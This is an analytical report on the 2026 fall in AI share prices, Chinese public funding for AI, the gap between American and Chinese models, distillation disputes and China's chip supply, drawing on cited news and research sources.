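The table lists share prices separately from finance and spending. Tencent's figures for both quarters come from The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026).

| Stage | Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | STAR 50, relative to past earnings | Nearly 250 times (peak) | About 100 times (26 October) | CNA |
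| Share prices | Nasdaq Composite | Record (6 October) | Year's gains lost (20 November) | The Standard |
| Share prices | American chip index | Record (June) | 43% lower (25 November) | CNA |
| Finance | DeepSeek's valuation | Over $50bn (June) | $86bn (November) | Global Times; The Straits Times |
| Finance | Large cloud companies' free cash flow over 12 months | $150.6bn (to June) | $62.4bn (to September) | Fitzgerald |
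| Spending | Large cloud companies' plans for 2026 | $720bn–$745bn (July) | $720bn–$740bn (October) | Fitzgerald |
| Spending | Tencent, quarterly capital expenditure | 52.8bn yuan (second quarter) | 81.4bn yuan (third quarter) | The Business Times |
| Spending | Alibaba, quarterly capital expenditure | 31.5bn yuan (third quarter of 2025) | 50.5bn yuan (third quarter of 2026) | 东方财富网 |

American data-centre cancellations doubled in the third quarter, when developers or local authorities halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). The fall in American shares did not cause these cancellations, because the quarter ended six days before the Nasdaq peaked. Local opposition better explains many of them. Residents object more to the electricity and water that data centres use, and to the risk of higher household bills, than to construction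 noise.

Some totals may also overstate how much has been cancelled. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of cancellations in 2026. That is close to the sum of McLaren's $64 billion and two earlier figures in Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, a Swedish report. The Swedish report gives $130 billion for projects that met local opposition in the first quarter and $68 billion for projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second. If the $260 billion comes from adding these three figures, it includes projects that may still go ahead.

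Delays would affect compute mainly from 2028. Most projects due in 2027 are already progressing, but UBS analysts think construction pauses threaten about 30% of the US capacity expected to be added in 2028. Goldman Sachs is more pessimistic about the near term. It expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on schedule, and about half of that planned for 2028. Political opposition can also make financing harder to get, because lenders now check for local support before they finance a site.

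### Why the shares fell

Some possible causes of the fall would hurt only American companies, while others would hurt Chinese companies too. A vote against data centres in Texas, for example, does not stop DeepSeek from building in Inner Mongolia, but doubts about whether AI will earn enough to repay its costs could reduce investment everywhere.

High valuations are the best explanation for the fall in Chinese AI shares. Traders saw no obvious trigger, and a company priced at 250 times earnings has little room to disappoint investors. Analysts also doubted that Chinese developers could make money from open-weight models or avoid a price war.

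The case is weaker for American shares, which were much cheaper relative to earnings. A study by academics at Cambridge University and London Business School, described in *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?*, used language models to analyse almost 800,000 articles from *The Economist* and put the probability of an American stock-market bubble at up to 97% at the end of September. But it also found that the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, when such collapses followed about 5.7% of the time. A measure built from press warnings may therefore reflect the mood more than the value of the companies.

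Debt and interest rates explain more of the American fall. The Federal Reserve raised rates in 2026 for the first time since 2023, and long-term government borrowing costs reached their highest level since 2002, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Higher rates make new data centres more expensive to finance and reduce what distant profits are worth today. They hurt neoclouds most, which fits the pattern of losses. Investors also worry about circular deals between AI companies.

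The midterm elections probably worsened the fall, which had begun before them. Voters in ten states considered at least 41 local measures to delay, ban or regulate data centres, and newly elected Democratic governors, including the one in Texas, called for an immediate moratorium. Chip shares were among those that fell most that week, which is consistent with investors expecting fewer data centres. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive later that month, giving investors another reason to sell.

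Two explanations for the fall apply mainly to particular Chinese companies. The first is weak consumer demand, which helps explain the fall in Alibaba's shares because online shopping pays for much of its AI work, but explains little about chip makers. The second is that Washington is moving towards a ban on Chinese equipment in American data centres. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which sell optical parts to those data centres, had fallen about 60% from their summer highs by late October. Both companies would lose sales under a ban, but they would also lose sales if American companies stopped building data centres.

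AI and chip shares fell around the world in September after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier AI development, and other industry leaders agreed. The call evidently caused the fall, but chip shares recovered within about a week, and the large cloud companies' combined spending plans for 2026 barely changed in October. Microsoft was the only one to cut its plans, which it blamed on late deliveries.

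### What a few months can show

The Chinese evidence is more useful so far, because Chinese shares fell earlier. Tencent and Alibaba both spent more between July and September, while the STAR 50 was collapsing, and neither announced a cut in November. A 40% fall in a country's technology shares therefore does not necessarily reduce spending at its largest AI companies within a few months. But both companies can draw on profits from other businesses, and Alibaba raised $10 billion in August. Start-ups without such profits or new funding might have responded differently.

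The US third-quarter figures describe spending before the fall. The large cloud companies' next results, due early in 2027, will be the first to cover a full quarter of falling share prices. Even those may show little change, because companies will still be paying for chips and buildings they ordered during the boom. New orders and revised plans for late 2027 would be better early signs of a spending cut. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics said in late October that the effect on financing in China could become clear over the next quarter or two.

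The downturn is also a poor test of whether China would keep developing AI if American investment collapsed. In a good test, American funding would collapse while China's funding and access to chips stayed the same. In 2026, shares fell in both countries, American companies kept spending, and the rules on chips changed in mid-November.

On 16 November the United States announced that data-centre operators in countries including Singapore and Malaysia would need a licence to buy advanced AI chips. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using those chips remotely. Banks soon stopped work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. Bankers feared breaking the new rule, so the pause is not evidence that the market fall had cut off Chinese finance.

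Research delays could be misread just as easily. Tencent said on 18 November that its next Hunyuan model might take longer to develop because advanced compute was less available, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026). The company blamed American chip restrictions and planned to keep its spending near a record.

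## Public money for AI in China

The Chinese state supports AI companies mainly by investing in them. Ministries, provinces and cities put public money into funds, the funds buy stakes in companies, and the state gets its money back if those companies go public or are sold. State banks also lend to the industry, and some cities offer start-ups cheap compute. If private investors withdrew, Beijing would probably use the same channels to replace their money.

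Announced sums are a poor guide to how much lost private investment public money could replace. Officials often announce a fund's fundraising target, which includes private money that nobody has promised yet, and the same yuan can be counted in the totals of several funds as it passes from one to another.

### How the state pays

By the end of 2024, government guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) of committed capital, according to Leia Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Investors have registered this money but have not necessarily paid it in. The total covers every industry and includes vehicles for building infrastructure. Without those vehicles, the funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, about 62% of their 10.39 trillion yuan target.

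AI companies received much less. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimates $16.7 billion a year, spreading the whole $184 billion estimate over 2013 to 2023 because most of the deals took place from 2013 onwards. That may be too high, because the underlying study defined AI companies very broadly, counting 9,623 of them, and because some of the money was private.

The announced size of a Chinese AI fund can be much larger than the amount of public money in it. Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026, but the city may contribute at most 35% of the total, and the city and its districts together at most 40%, according to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*. Local government will therefore pay no more than 8 billion yuan, and at least 12 billion must come from elsewhere. The fund is starting with three sub-funds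 of 500 million to 3 billion yuan each, so it could begin with as little as 1.5 billion.

The central government uses the same method on a larger scale. In 2025 it launched a national venture capital guidance fund with 100 billion yuan, and officials hope the fund will attract a trillion yuan over its 20-year life. It invests in three regional funds, which then invest in smaller funds usually run by private venture firms. By Wang's count, the regional funds have signed more than 25 deals in AI, chips, quantum technology, drugs and other fields. If the government spread its 100 billion yuan evenly over 20 years, it would invest 5 billion a year. Alibaba spent that much on capital expenditure every nine days in the third quarter.

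State-owned companies and investment firms run a separate, larger group of funds. These funds have reached a combined size of 16.8 trillion yuan across all industries since the first one opened, according to 每经网's *基金更小，投向更硬* (2026). In the first three quarters of 2026, they made 156% more direct investments in AI companies than a year earlier, and only semiconductors attracted more of their deals. The amount of money invested may have grown more slowly than the number of deals. Investors set up 22% more of these funds than in the same period of 2025, but the new funds' combined size was 14% smaller, so the average new fund was about 30% smaller.

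The state can make a large profit from a successful investment. Hefei, a city in eastern China, put 10 million yuan into the memory-chip maker CXMT in 2016, when the company had no products or customers. According to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*, the city took stakes in CXMT instead of giving it grants, and the company raised $8.6 billion when it listed in 2026. Hefei could sell some of its shares and invest the proceeds in other companies.

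The central government has its own fund for chips, widely known as the Big Fund. Its third phase opened in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, compared with 138.7 billion for the first phase in 2014 and 204 billion for the second in 2019. Taipei Times (2024) reported that the Finance Ministry holds 17% of the third phase, the investment arm of a state development bank holds 10.5%, and five large state banks hold about 6% each. It is unclear how much the third phase has invested so far.

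The National AI Industry Investment Fund, set up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, gets part of its money from the third phase of the Big Fund, according to 环球网's *国家人工智能产业投资基金成立* (2025). Adding the two funds' totals would therefore count some money twice.

The largest sum for AI alone comes from the state-owned Bank of China, which promised in January 2025 to provide at least a trillion yuan of financial support to the AI industry over five years, or an average of 200 billion a year. Unlike grants, loans have to be repaid, and the programme covers the whole industry, from suppliers to companies that use AI.

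Direct research funding is smaller and harder to measure. Recorded Future, a security research company, estimates with low confidence that the central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research and development. That is roughly what the US government spends on civilian AI research, narrowly defined.

Cities also help developers get compute. An AI incubator in Shanghai offers start-ups "compute gift packages" from 16 suppliers, according to 上海市科委, the city's science and technology commission. The state can also create demand. Policy analyst Kendra Schaefer told Marketplace's *Does AI look like a bubble in China, too?* that the state had ordered one of China's biggest dairy companies to build a language model about milk and nutrition. Reliable national totals for compute subsidies and government purchases of AI are hard to find, so any estimate of public spending on AI will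 miss some of it.

| Channel | Announced sum | Period | Known spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds, all industries | 7.7tn yuan committed | To the end of 2024 | About $184bn in AI companies, 2000–2023 | Wang; Recorded Future |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 100bn yuan, intended to attract 1tn | 20 years from 2025 | More than 25 deals, value unclear | Wang; Recorded Future |
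| Big Fund, third phase | 344bn yuan | From May 2024 | Unclear | Taipei Times |
| National AI fund | 60bn yuan, partly from the Big Fund | From January 2025 | Unclear | 环球网 |
| Bank of China programme | At least 1tn yuan | Five years from January 2025 | Unclear | Recorded Future |
| Guangzhou AI fund | 20bn yuan, at most 8bn from local government | From April 2026 | Unclear | Macao News |
| Central research funding | No single total | Every year | Several billion dollars (low confidence) | Recorded Future |

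### What the money buys

Public money goes mainly to chips, robots and the use of AI in industry. The third phase of the Big Fund, which invests in chips, is nearly six times the size of the national AI fund. The AI fund has to cover compute, data, robots and self-driving vehicles.

The industry as a whole has a similar balance. China Daily (2026) reported a government research institute's estimate that China's AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Applications made up 55% of it and the foundational segment, which includes infrastructure, 38%. That leaves about 7%, or 84 billion yuan, for models and the software frameworks used to build them. These figures measure the size of the industry, so they are only indirect evidence of where investors put their money.

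Robots are the clearest case of investors following the state. In November 2023 the industry ministry called humanoid robots a potentially disruptive technology, and provinces and cities soon set up funds for them. Start-ups that build robots and other AI-controlled machines raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. DeepSeek raised about the same amount in its first funding round, in June 2026.

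The state appears to have played only a supporting role in DeepSeek's funding round. In May, Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) described the national AI fund as the lead investor. But *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the largest investor was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money. The state has still invested in many of China's best-known technology companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Unitree and CXMT, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

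Public money also pays for researchers. Recorded Future ranked institutions by the number of papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted between 2021 and 2024. Tsinghua University came first and Peking University second, and two Chinese government research institutes came 11th and 12th. No state-owned company made the top 15. Universities could keep employing AI researchers after a collapse in private investment, but they would struggle to give those researchers as much compute as Alibaba or Tencent can.

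The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, moves further towards AI adoption. The Communist Party's proposals for it, published in October 2025, backed the "AI+" programme and called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. In January 2026, eight government departments issued a plan for AI in manufacturing. Under new rules issued around the same time, government investment funds receive guidance on where to invest and are assessed on their choices, according to the credit-rating agency 大公国际 (2026). In a downturn, these assessments would give fund managers more reason to keep backing AI in factories than to rescue a company training a very large model.

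### The venture capital decline of 2018 to 2024

China has already been through one withdrawal of private money. In 2018, deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital deals. By 2023 their share had fallen to about 20%, according to Wang. The share of Chinese venture fundraising that went to funds raising money in dollars fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

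Washington and Beijing both contributed to the decline in private investment. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, and many foreign firms split off or shrank their Chinese operations before the limits took effect. Chinese regulators had already restricted the wealth-management products that supplied much of the domestic private money, and in 2021 they began a crackdown on internet companies that included a record fine for Alibaba. In 2024 venture fundraising fell to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state investors supplied 82% of new contributions to funds.

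The state does not appear to have made up for the lost private money during the worst of the decline. State investors had already supplied just under 79% of the money committed to private equity funds in 2021, according to data cited by Chen. If that figure is comparable with the later one, the state's share rose so little that a fall of more than 4% in total fundraising would mean the state put in less money as well. This is only a rough check, because the figures may come from different data sets.

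*Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026) reports that state investors' share passed 90% in 2025 and that fundraising recovered to 1.05 trillion yuan in 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. Independent investors have not recovered in the same way. In June 2026, no new private equity or venture capital managers registered with the industry's official association, for the first time since registration began 12 years earlier.

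Chinese AI kept advancing while venture capital shrank. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, although many were nearly identical. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. Recorded Future estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and catching up.

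In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated a larger gap, with DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Tech Times. The two estimates used different tests, so they do not prove that the gap grew. But the larger gap appeared after state funding had started to recover, which is hard to explain if a shortage of venture capital was the main limit on Chinese progress.

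DeepSeek did not need venture capital to build R1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his fortune from a hedge fund, and the company took no outside investment until 2026. Even then, Tech Times reported that it opened a funding round to offer employees shares after rivals began recruiting its researchers.

The decline in foreign venture capital in China suggests that a country can lose most of this funding without falling far behind in AI if it has other sources. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could fund AI from their other businesses, and DeepSeek could rely on its founder, Liang Wenfeng. A collapse in AI investment might affect all of these sources at once, and it could happen within months, whereas foreign investors withdrew from China over several years.

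Frontier models have also become much more expensive to train. A wealthy founder could pay for R1, but DeepSeek raised roughly 150 billion yuan in two funding rounds in 2026. The years before 2025 are therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers could now manage without outside money.

### Insulation and underinvestment

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would cope better than the United States with a collapse in AI investment. Chinese AI is funded by the state and private investors, and universities, smaller companies and hedge funds do some of the research. Chinese developers also favour cheap open models and gradual improvements, so they rely less on investors who expect a breakthrough. If American companies responded to a crash by raising prices and seeking military contracts, Chinese companies could win customers in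 poorer countries.

The argument that public money would protect Chinese AI from a collapse in investment is stronger for adoption than for frontier development, because existing models stay usable after investors lose interest. Training a much better model takes new money, most of which has come from companies that also depend on markets. Chatham House accepts that China is not completely protected from shocks. The 2026 fall in Chinese AI shares supports this, although spending at the largest companies has held up.

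According to a July 2026 article in Caixin Global, China risks investing too little in AI and falling permanently behind. The argument is that AI benefits the whole economy in ways developers cannot fully charge for, so private companies invest less in it than would be best for society. In the United States, enthusiastic investors have made up for this by funding spending that ordinary profit calculations would not justify, but China has no comparable investment boom.

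On this view, Chinese investment is held back because export controls make advanced chips hard to buy, low wages reduce the gain from automation, and the long property slump and weak consumer demand have lowered companies' profit expectations. The proposed remedy is for the state and its banks to pay for more computing centres, even if some of the money is wasted.

If underinvestment is the main problem for Chinese AI developers, a collapse in American AI investment would remove one of their disadvantages without giving them any more money. China might catch up because the United States had slowed, while Chinese progress stayed the same or slowed too. China would then be stronger relative to the United States but would not reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and American officials would need to treat those two concerns separately.

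Not all Chinese economists want their country to copy American spending. *Three warnings of the U.S.'s AI predicament* (Shen, 2026) argues that China should guard against speculative bubbles and examine more closely whether AI investments can make money. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Marketplace that limits on chips and other supplies were holding back Chinese data centres more than fear of a bubble was. If he is right, extra public money would raise research spending only as far as developers could buy chips.

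### What the state could afford

If Tencent and Alibaba halved their capital expenditure from third-quarter levels, they would spend about 66 billion yuan less each quarter, or 264 billion a year. The national AI fund's entire 60 billion yuan would cover that gap for less than three months.

The central government can draw on much more money than that. In 2026 it arranged 800 billion yuan for 1,417 major projects, partly by selling very long-term bonds, SteelOrbis (2026) reported. Replacing half of the two companies' capital expenditure would cost about a third of that sum. Beijing could probably afford it for a year or two if it made AI a high enough priority. But the 800 billion yuan also pays for railways, water projects, universities and underground pipes, so the government would have to borrow more or cut some of that spending.

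Local governments have less room to spend, even though they run many of the funds. For years they relied on selling land to property developers, and the property slump cut that income while their debts remained. China's economic growth is also slower than in earlier decades, at 4.6% in the first three quarters of 2026 according to Global Times' *China’s central bank governor says the country’s AI financing structure ‘healthy’*. Tight budgets may help explain why new state funds have become smaller, although officials have also deliberately moved away from very large general funds.

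A market collapse would also weaken these funds because many depend on private money, which might not come. If no outside investors joined Guangzhou's 20 billion yuan fund, it would have at most 8 billion yuan from the city and its districts, unless they changed the rules and contributed more.

State funds also need to sell old investments before they can reuse the money. By the third quarter of 2026, they had exited only 26% to 30% of the companies in which they invested directly between 2018 and 2020. 投中网's *国资基金迎来退出高峰，七成存量投资仍待退出* (2026) reports that about 70% of existing investments have yet to be sold. The funds usually exit through a stock-market listing or a takeover. Both become harder when share prices fall, so Hefei's method of reinvesting its gains works best in a rising market.

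Private investors could make a downturn worse by asking for their money back. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a redemption clause. If the company misses a target, such as a date for listing its shares, the investor can make it buy back the stake with interest. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is also personally liable. A start-up could therefore face a large bill just when it could not raise new money.

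Much of the state's own money is invested under pressure for quick results. A national fund may run for 20 years, but the local officials who help choose its investments change jobs every three to five years and want results before they leave. They often require a company to invest in their area in return for funding. Wang argues that these conditions push companies towards quick, visible projects. A developer that expected to lose money for several years while building a better model would find it hard to meet them.

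State-led investment has also wasted a lot of computing capacity. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many centres have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush to build competing language models "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Earlier state investment in chips also led to failures and corruption scandals (Fortune, 2024).

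The state can achieve its goals despite waste. Competition between Chinese model developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90%, which hurt the companies but made AI cheaper to adopt. Wang compares this with electric vehicles, where roughly 400 of about 500 start-ups closed and the survivors became strong exporters. A shakeout could similarly strengthen AI applications, but it would help frontier research less if developers had no profits left to spend on the next model.

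On 3 December the governor of China's central bank, Pan Gongsheng, said the bank would improve its system of financial support for AI companies and make their funding stronger and more diverse, according to Xinhua's *China's central bank to strengthen financing support for AI companies* (2026). He did not say how much money would be involved. Reuters' *China's central bank to assess AI impact, keep policy supportive, governor says* adds that the bank will keep its monetary policy loose, which should make borrowing cheaper.

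Cheaper loans would help Tencent, which has profits to repay them, more than a start-up that loses money. Pan said that China's main model developers rely more on selling shares than on debt, and he presented this as a strength. They would therefore have less to repay in a crash, unless their investors hold redemption clauses. But they would still need investors to buy their shares, and a central bank can usually encourage bank lending more easily than share purchases. Pan also warned that AI-related risks in one country could spread to others through financial markets.

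## How much Chinese progress depends on American spending and chips

Chinese developers get money from abroad, learn from American research and models, and train on chips that American companies designed. If American AI investment collapsed, they would have less new American work to learn from. That loss would take time to matter, because a developer six months behind would still have six months of existing American work to catch up with. But a collapse would also leave more chips idle and engineers unemployed, and American developers might raise their prices or drop some customers, which could help their Chinese competitors.

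### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American.

Government testers disagree about whether the gap is widening. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which made the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinks it is, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thinks it is narrowing. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK institute found leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

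Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI tests models in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was closer to the older GPT-5 in cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning. The Decoder also suspects CAISI of a political agenda, and notes that an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

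Cybersecurity does seem to be a weakness. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 topped a public coding leaderboard. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

Rankings based on people's preferences make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the top American model at 1,503 in March and the top Chinese one at 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Many everyday questions do not need the strongest model,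 so these ratings are weak evidence of who is ahead in frontier research.

Even on one set of tests, the gap in months between Chinese and American models depends on how analysts calculate it. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores rise in jumps as new models are released, and that models rarely have equal scores. An analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model scoring just above or just below it, or fit smooth lines to both countries' results.

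Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months, so the same gap can be described as either four months or seven.

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, but rankings change quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). The gap may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months as American restrictions take effect.

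### What Chinese developers learn from American work

The most disputed way of learning from American models is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model on the answers. This is cheaper than producing training data of the same quality from scratch.

In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI (Z.AI), according to the Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. The FBI and two other American security agencies made similar accusations that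 month.

Reuters journalists analysed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Beijing rejects the American accusations. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because the company changed the model's architecture.

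It is harder to show how much distillation helps. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. Heffernan reports that, by IFP's analysis, this advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that lead roughly in half, to 6.5 months.

The 13-month estimate is plausible, because a 16-fold advantage equals just over 12 months of growth if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. But published research, researchers changing jobs and good Chinese engineering would also shorten the lead, and their effects are hard to separate from those of distillation. The 6.5-month estimate is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on distillation's effect than to a central estimate.

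Anthropic claims that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of export controls. Its estimate does not separate the effects of distillation and chips. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter rules.

Recent delays are better evidence. Zhipu AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, and an unnamed source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. New American limits on overseas computing took effect only on 19 November, so they cannot explain much of the delay so far, but the same source said the limits could push the release into 2027.

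Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If American investment collapsed and a less profitable developer failed, Google and Meta could probably keep releasing strong models. Chinese developers would then lose some of the American models they distill, but probably not all of them.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, when developers refine an already trained model. It therefore delays smaller updates first. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, uses far more compute, so a chip shortage does more harm to the next generation of models.

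Chinese developers can also learn from American work without using the models' outputs. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's breakthrough convinces others that they can match it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI showed its first reasoning models.

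Knowing which methods work saves AI developers a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went on experiments and other research. A competitor that knew which experiments had succeeded could skip many of the failed ones, though it would still need to run some experiments of its own.

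If American developers stopped producing breakthroughs, Chinese developers would have to do more of this exploration themselves, with much less compute. The effect would appear gradually over the four to eight months they take to catch up with existing models. Distillation could end sooner if American companies closed their services or raised prices sharply.

### China's supply of chips

Estimates of China's total compute vary widely. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. By October IFP's estimate was 4.6 million, and it expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews. Both organizations' estimates include compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP expects US-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total.

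Chinese officials and engineers often use broader measures of computing capacity. Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) quotes a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who says China has 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States has 46%. That roughly two-to-one ratio is hard to reconcile with a 16-fold American advantage in AI training unless his figures include a lot of computing that is not useful for training large models.

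China makes many AI chips, but they are weak. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025 and about 13% of the world market. Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier, but Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. IFP, cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of American production.

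The main limit on Huawei's AI chip production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory these chips need. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production should then improve, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

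Developers can train models on Huawei chips, but not always reliably. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). JPMorganChase says DeepSeek reportedly trained its later V4 model on them. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can handle long training runs at close to Western performance.

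Legal imports are small because both governments restrict them. Since January 2026, Washington has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but it requires the chips to stay there. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly in their overseas operations. It is therefore hard for a company to satisfy both governments. Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

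Smuggling has probably supplied much more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute at the time. Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

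Renting chips abroad has been the easiest way for Chinese companies to use the newest ones. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute and a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. South-east Asia hosts about two-thirds of this overseas demand, according to figures from the bank Natixis in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*.

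The November rule could cut off most of this supply. It requires a licence when an overseas data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, China's frontier compute will be delayed by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops. Stopping half would therefore delay it by five or six months. The delay in capabilities would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can still learn from American models.

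Chinese AI companies differ in how much losing overseas compute would slow them. Moonshot rents most of its training compute from overseas providers and usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, one source told Reuters. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei for longer, so they should find it easier to switch to its chips.

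### Whether chips or money set the limit

Christopher Beddor of Gavekal Dragonomics told CNA that the real constraint on China's AI ambitions was access to chips, not finance. That agrees with what Chris McGuire told Marketplace a year earlier. If they are right, Chinese developers could lose some funding without buying less compute.

Suppose a developer has enough money for 100 units of compute but can get only 60. It could lose 40% of its money and still buy all 60. If it lost 60%, it could afford only 40 units, and money would become the limit.

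China's largest companies appear to be in the first position. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk says these chips would have added about as much compute as China rents in total. Oracle also cancelled a plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

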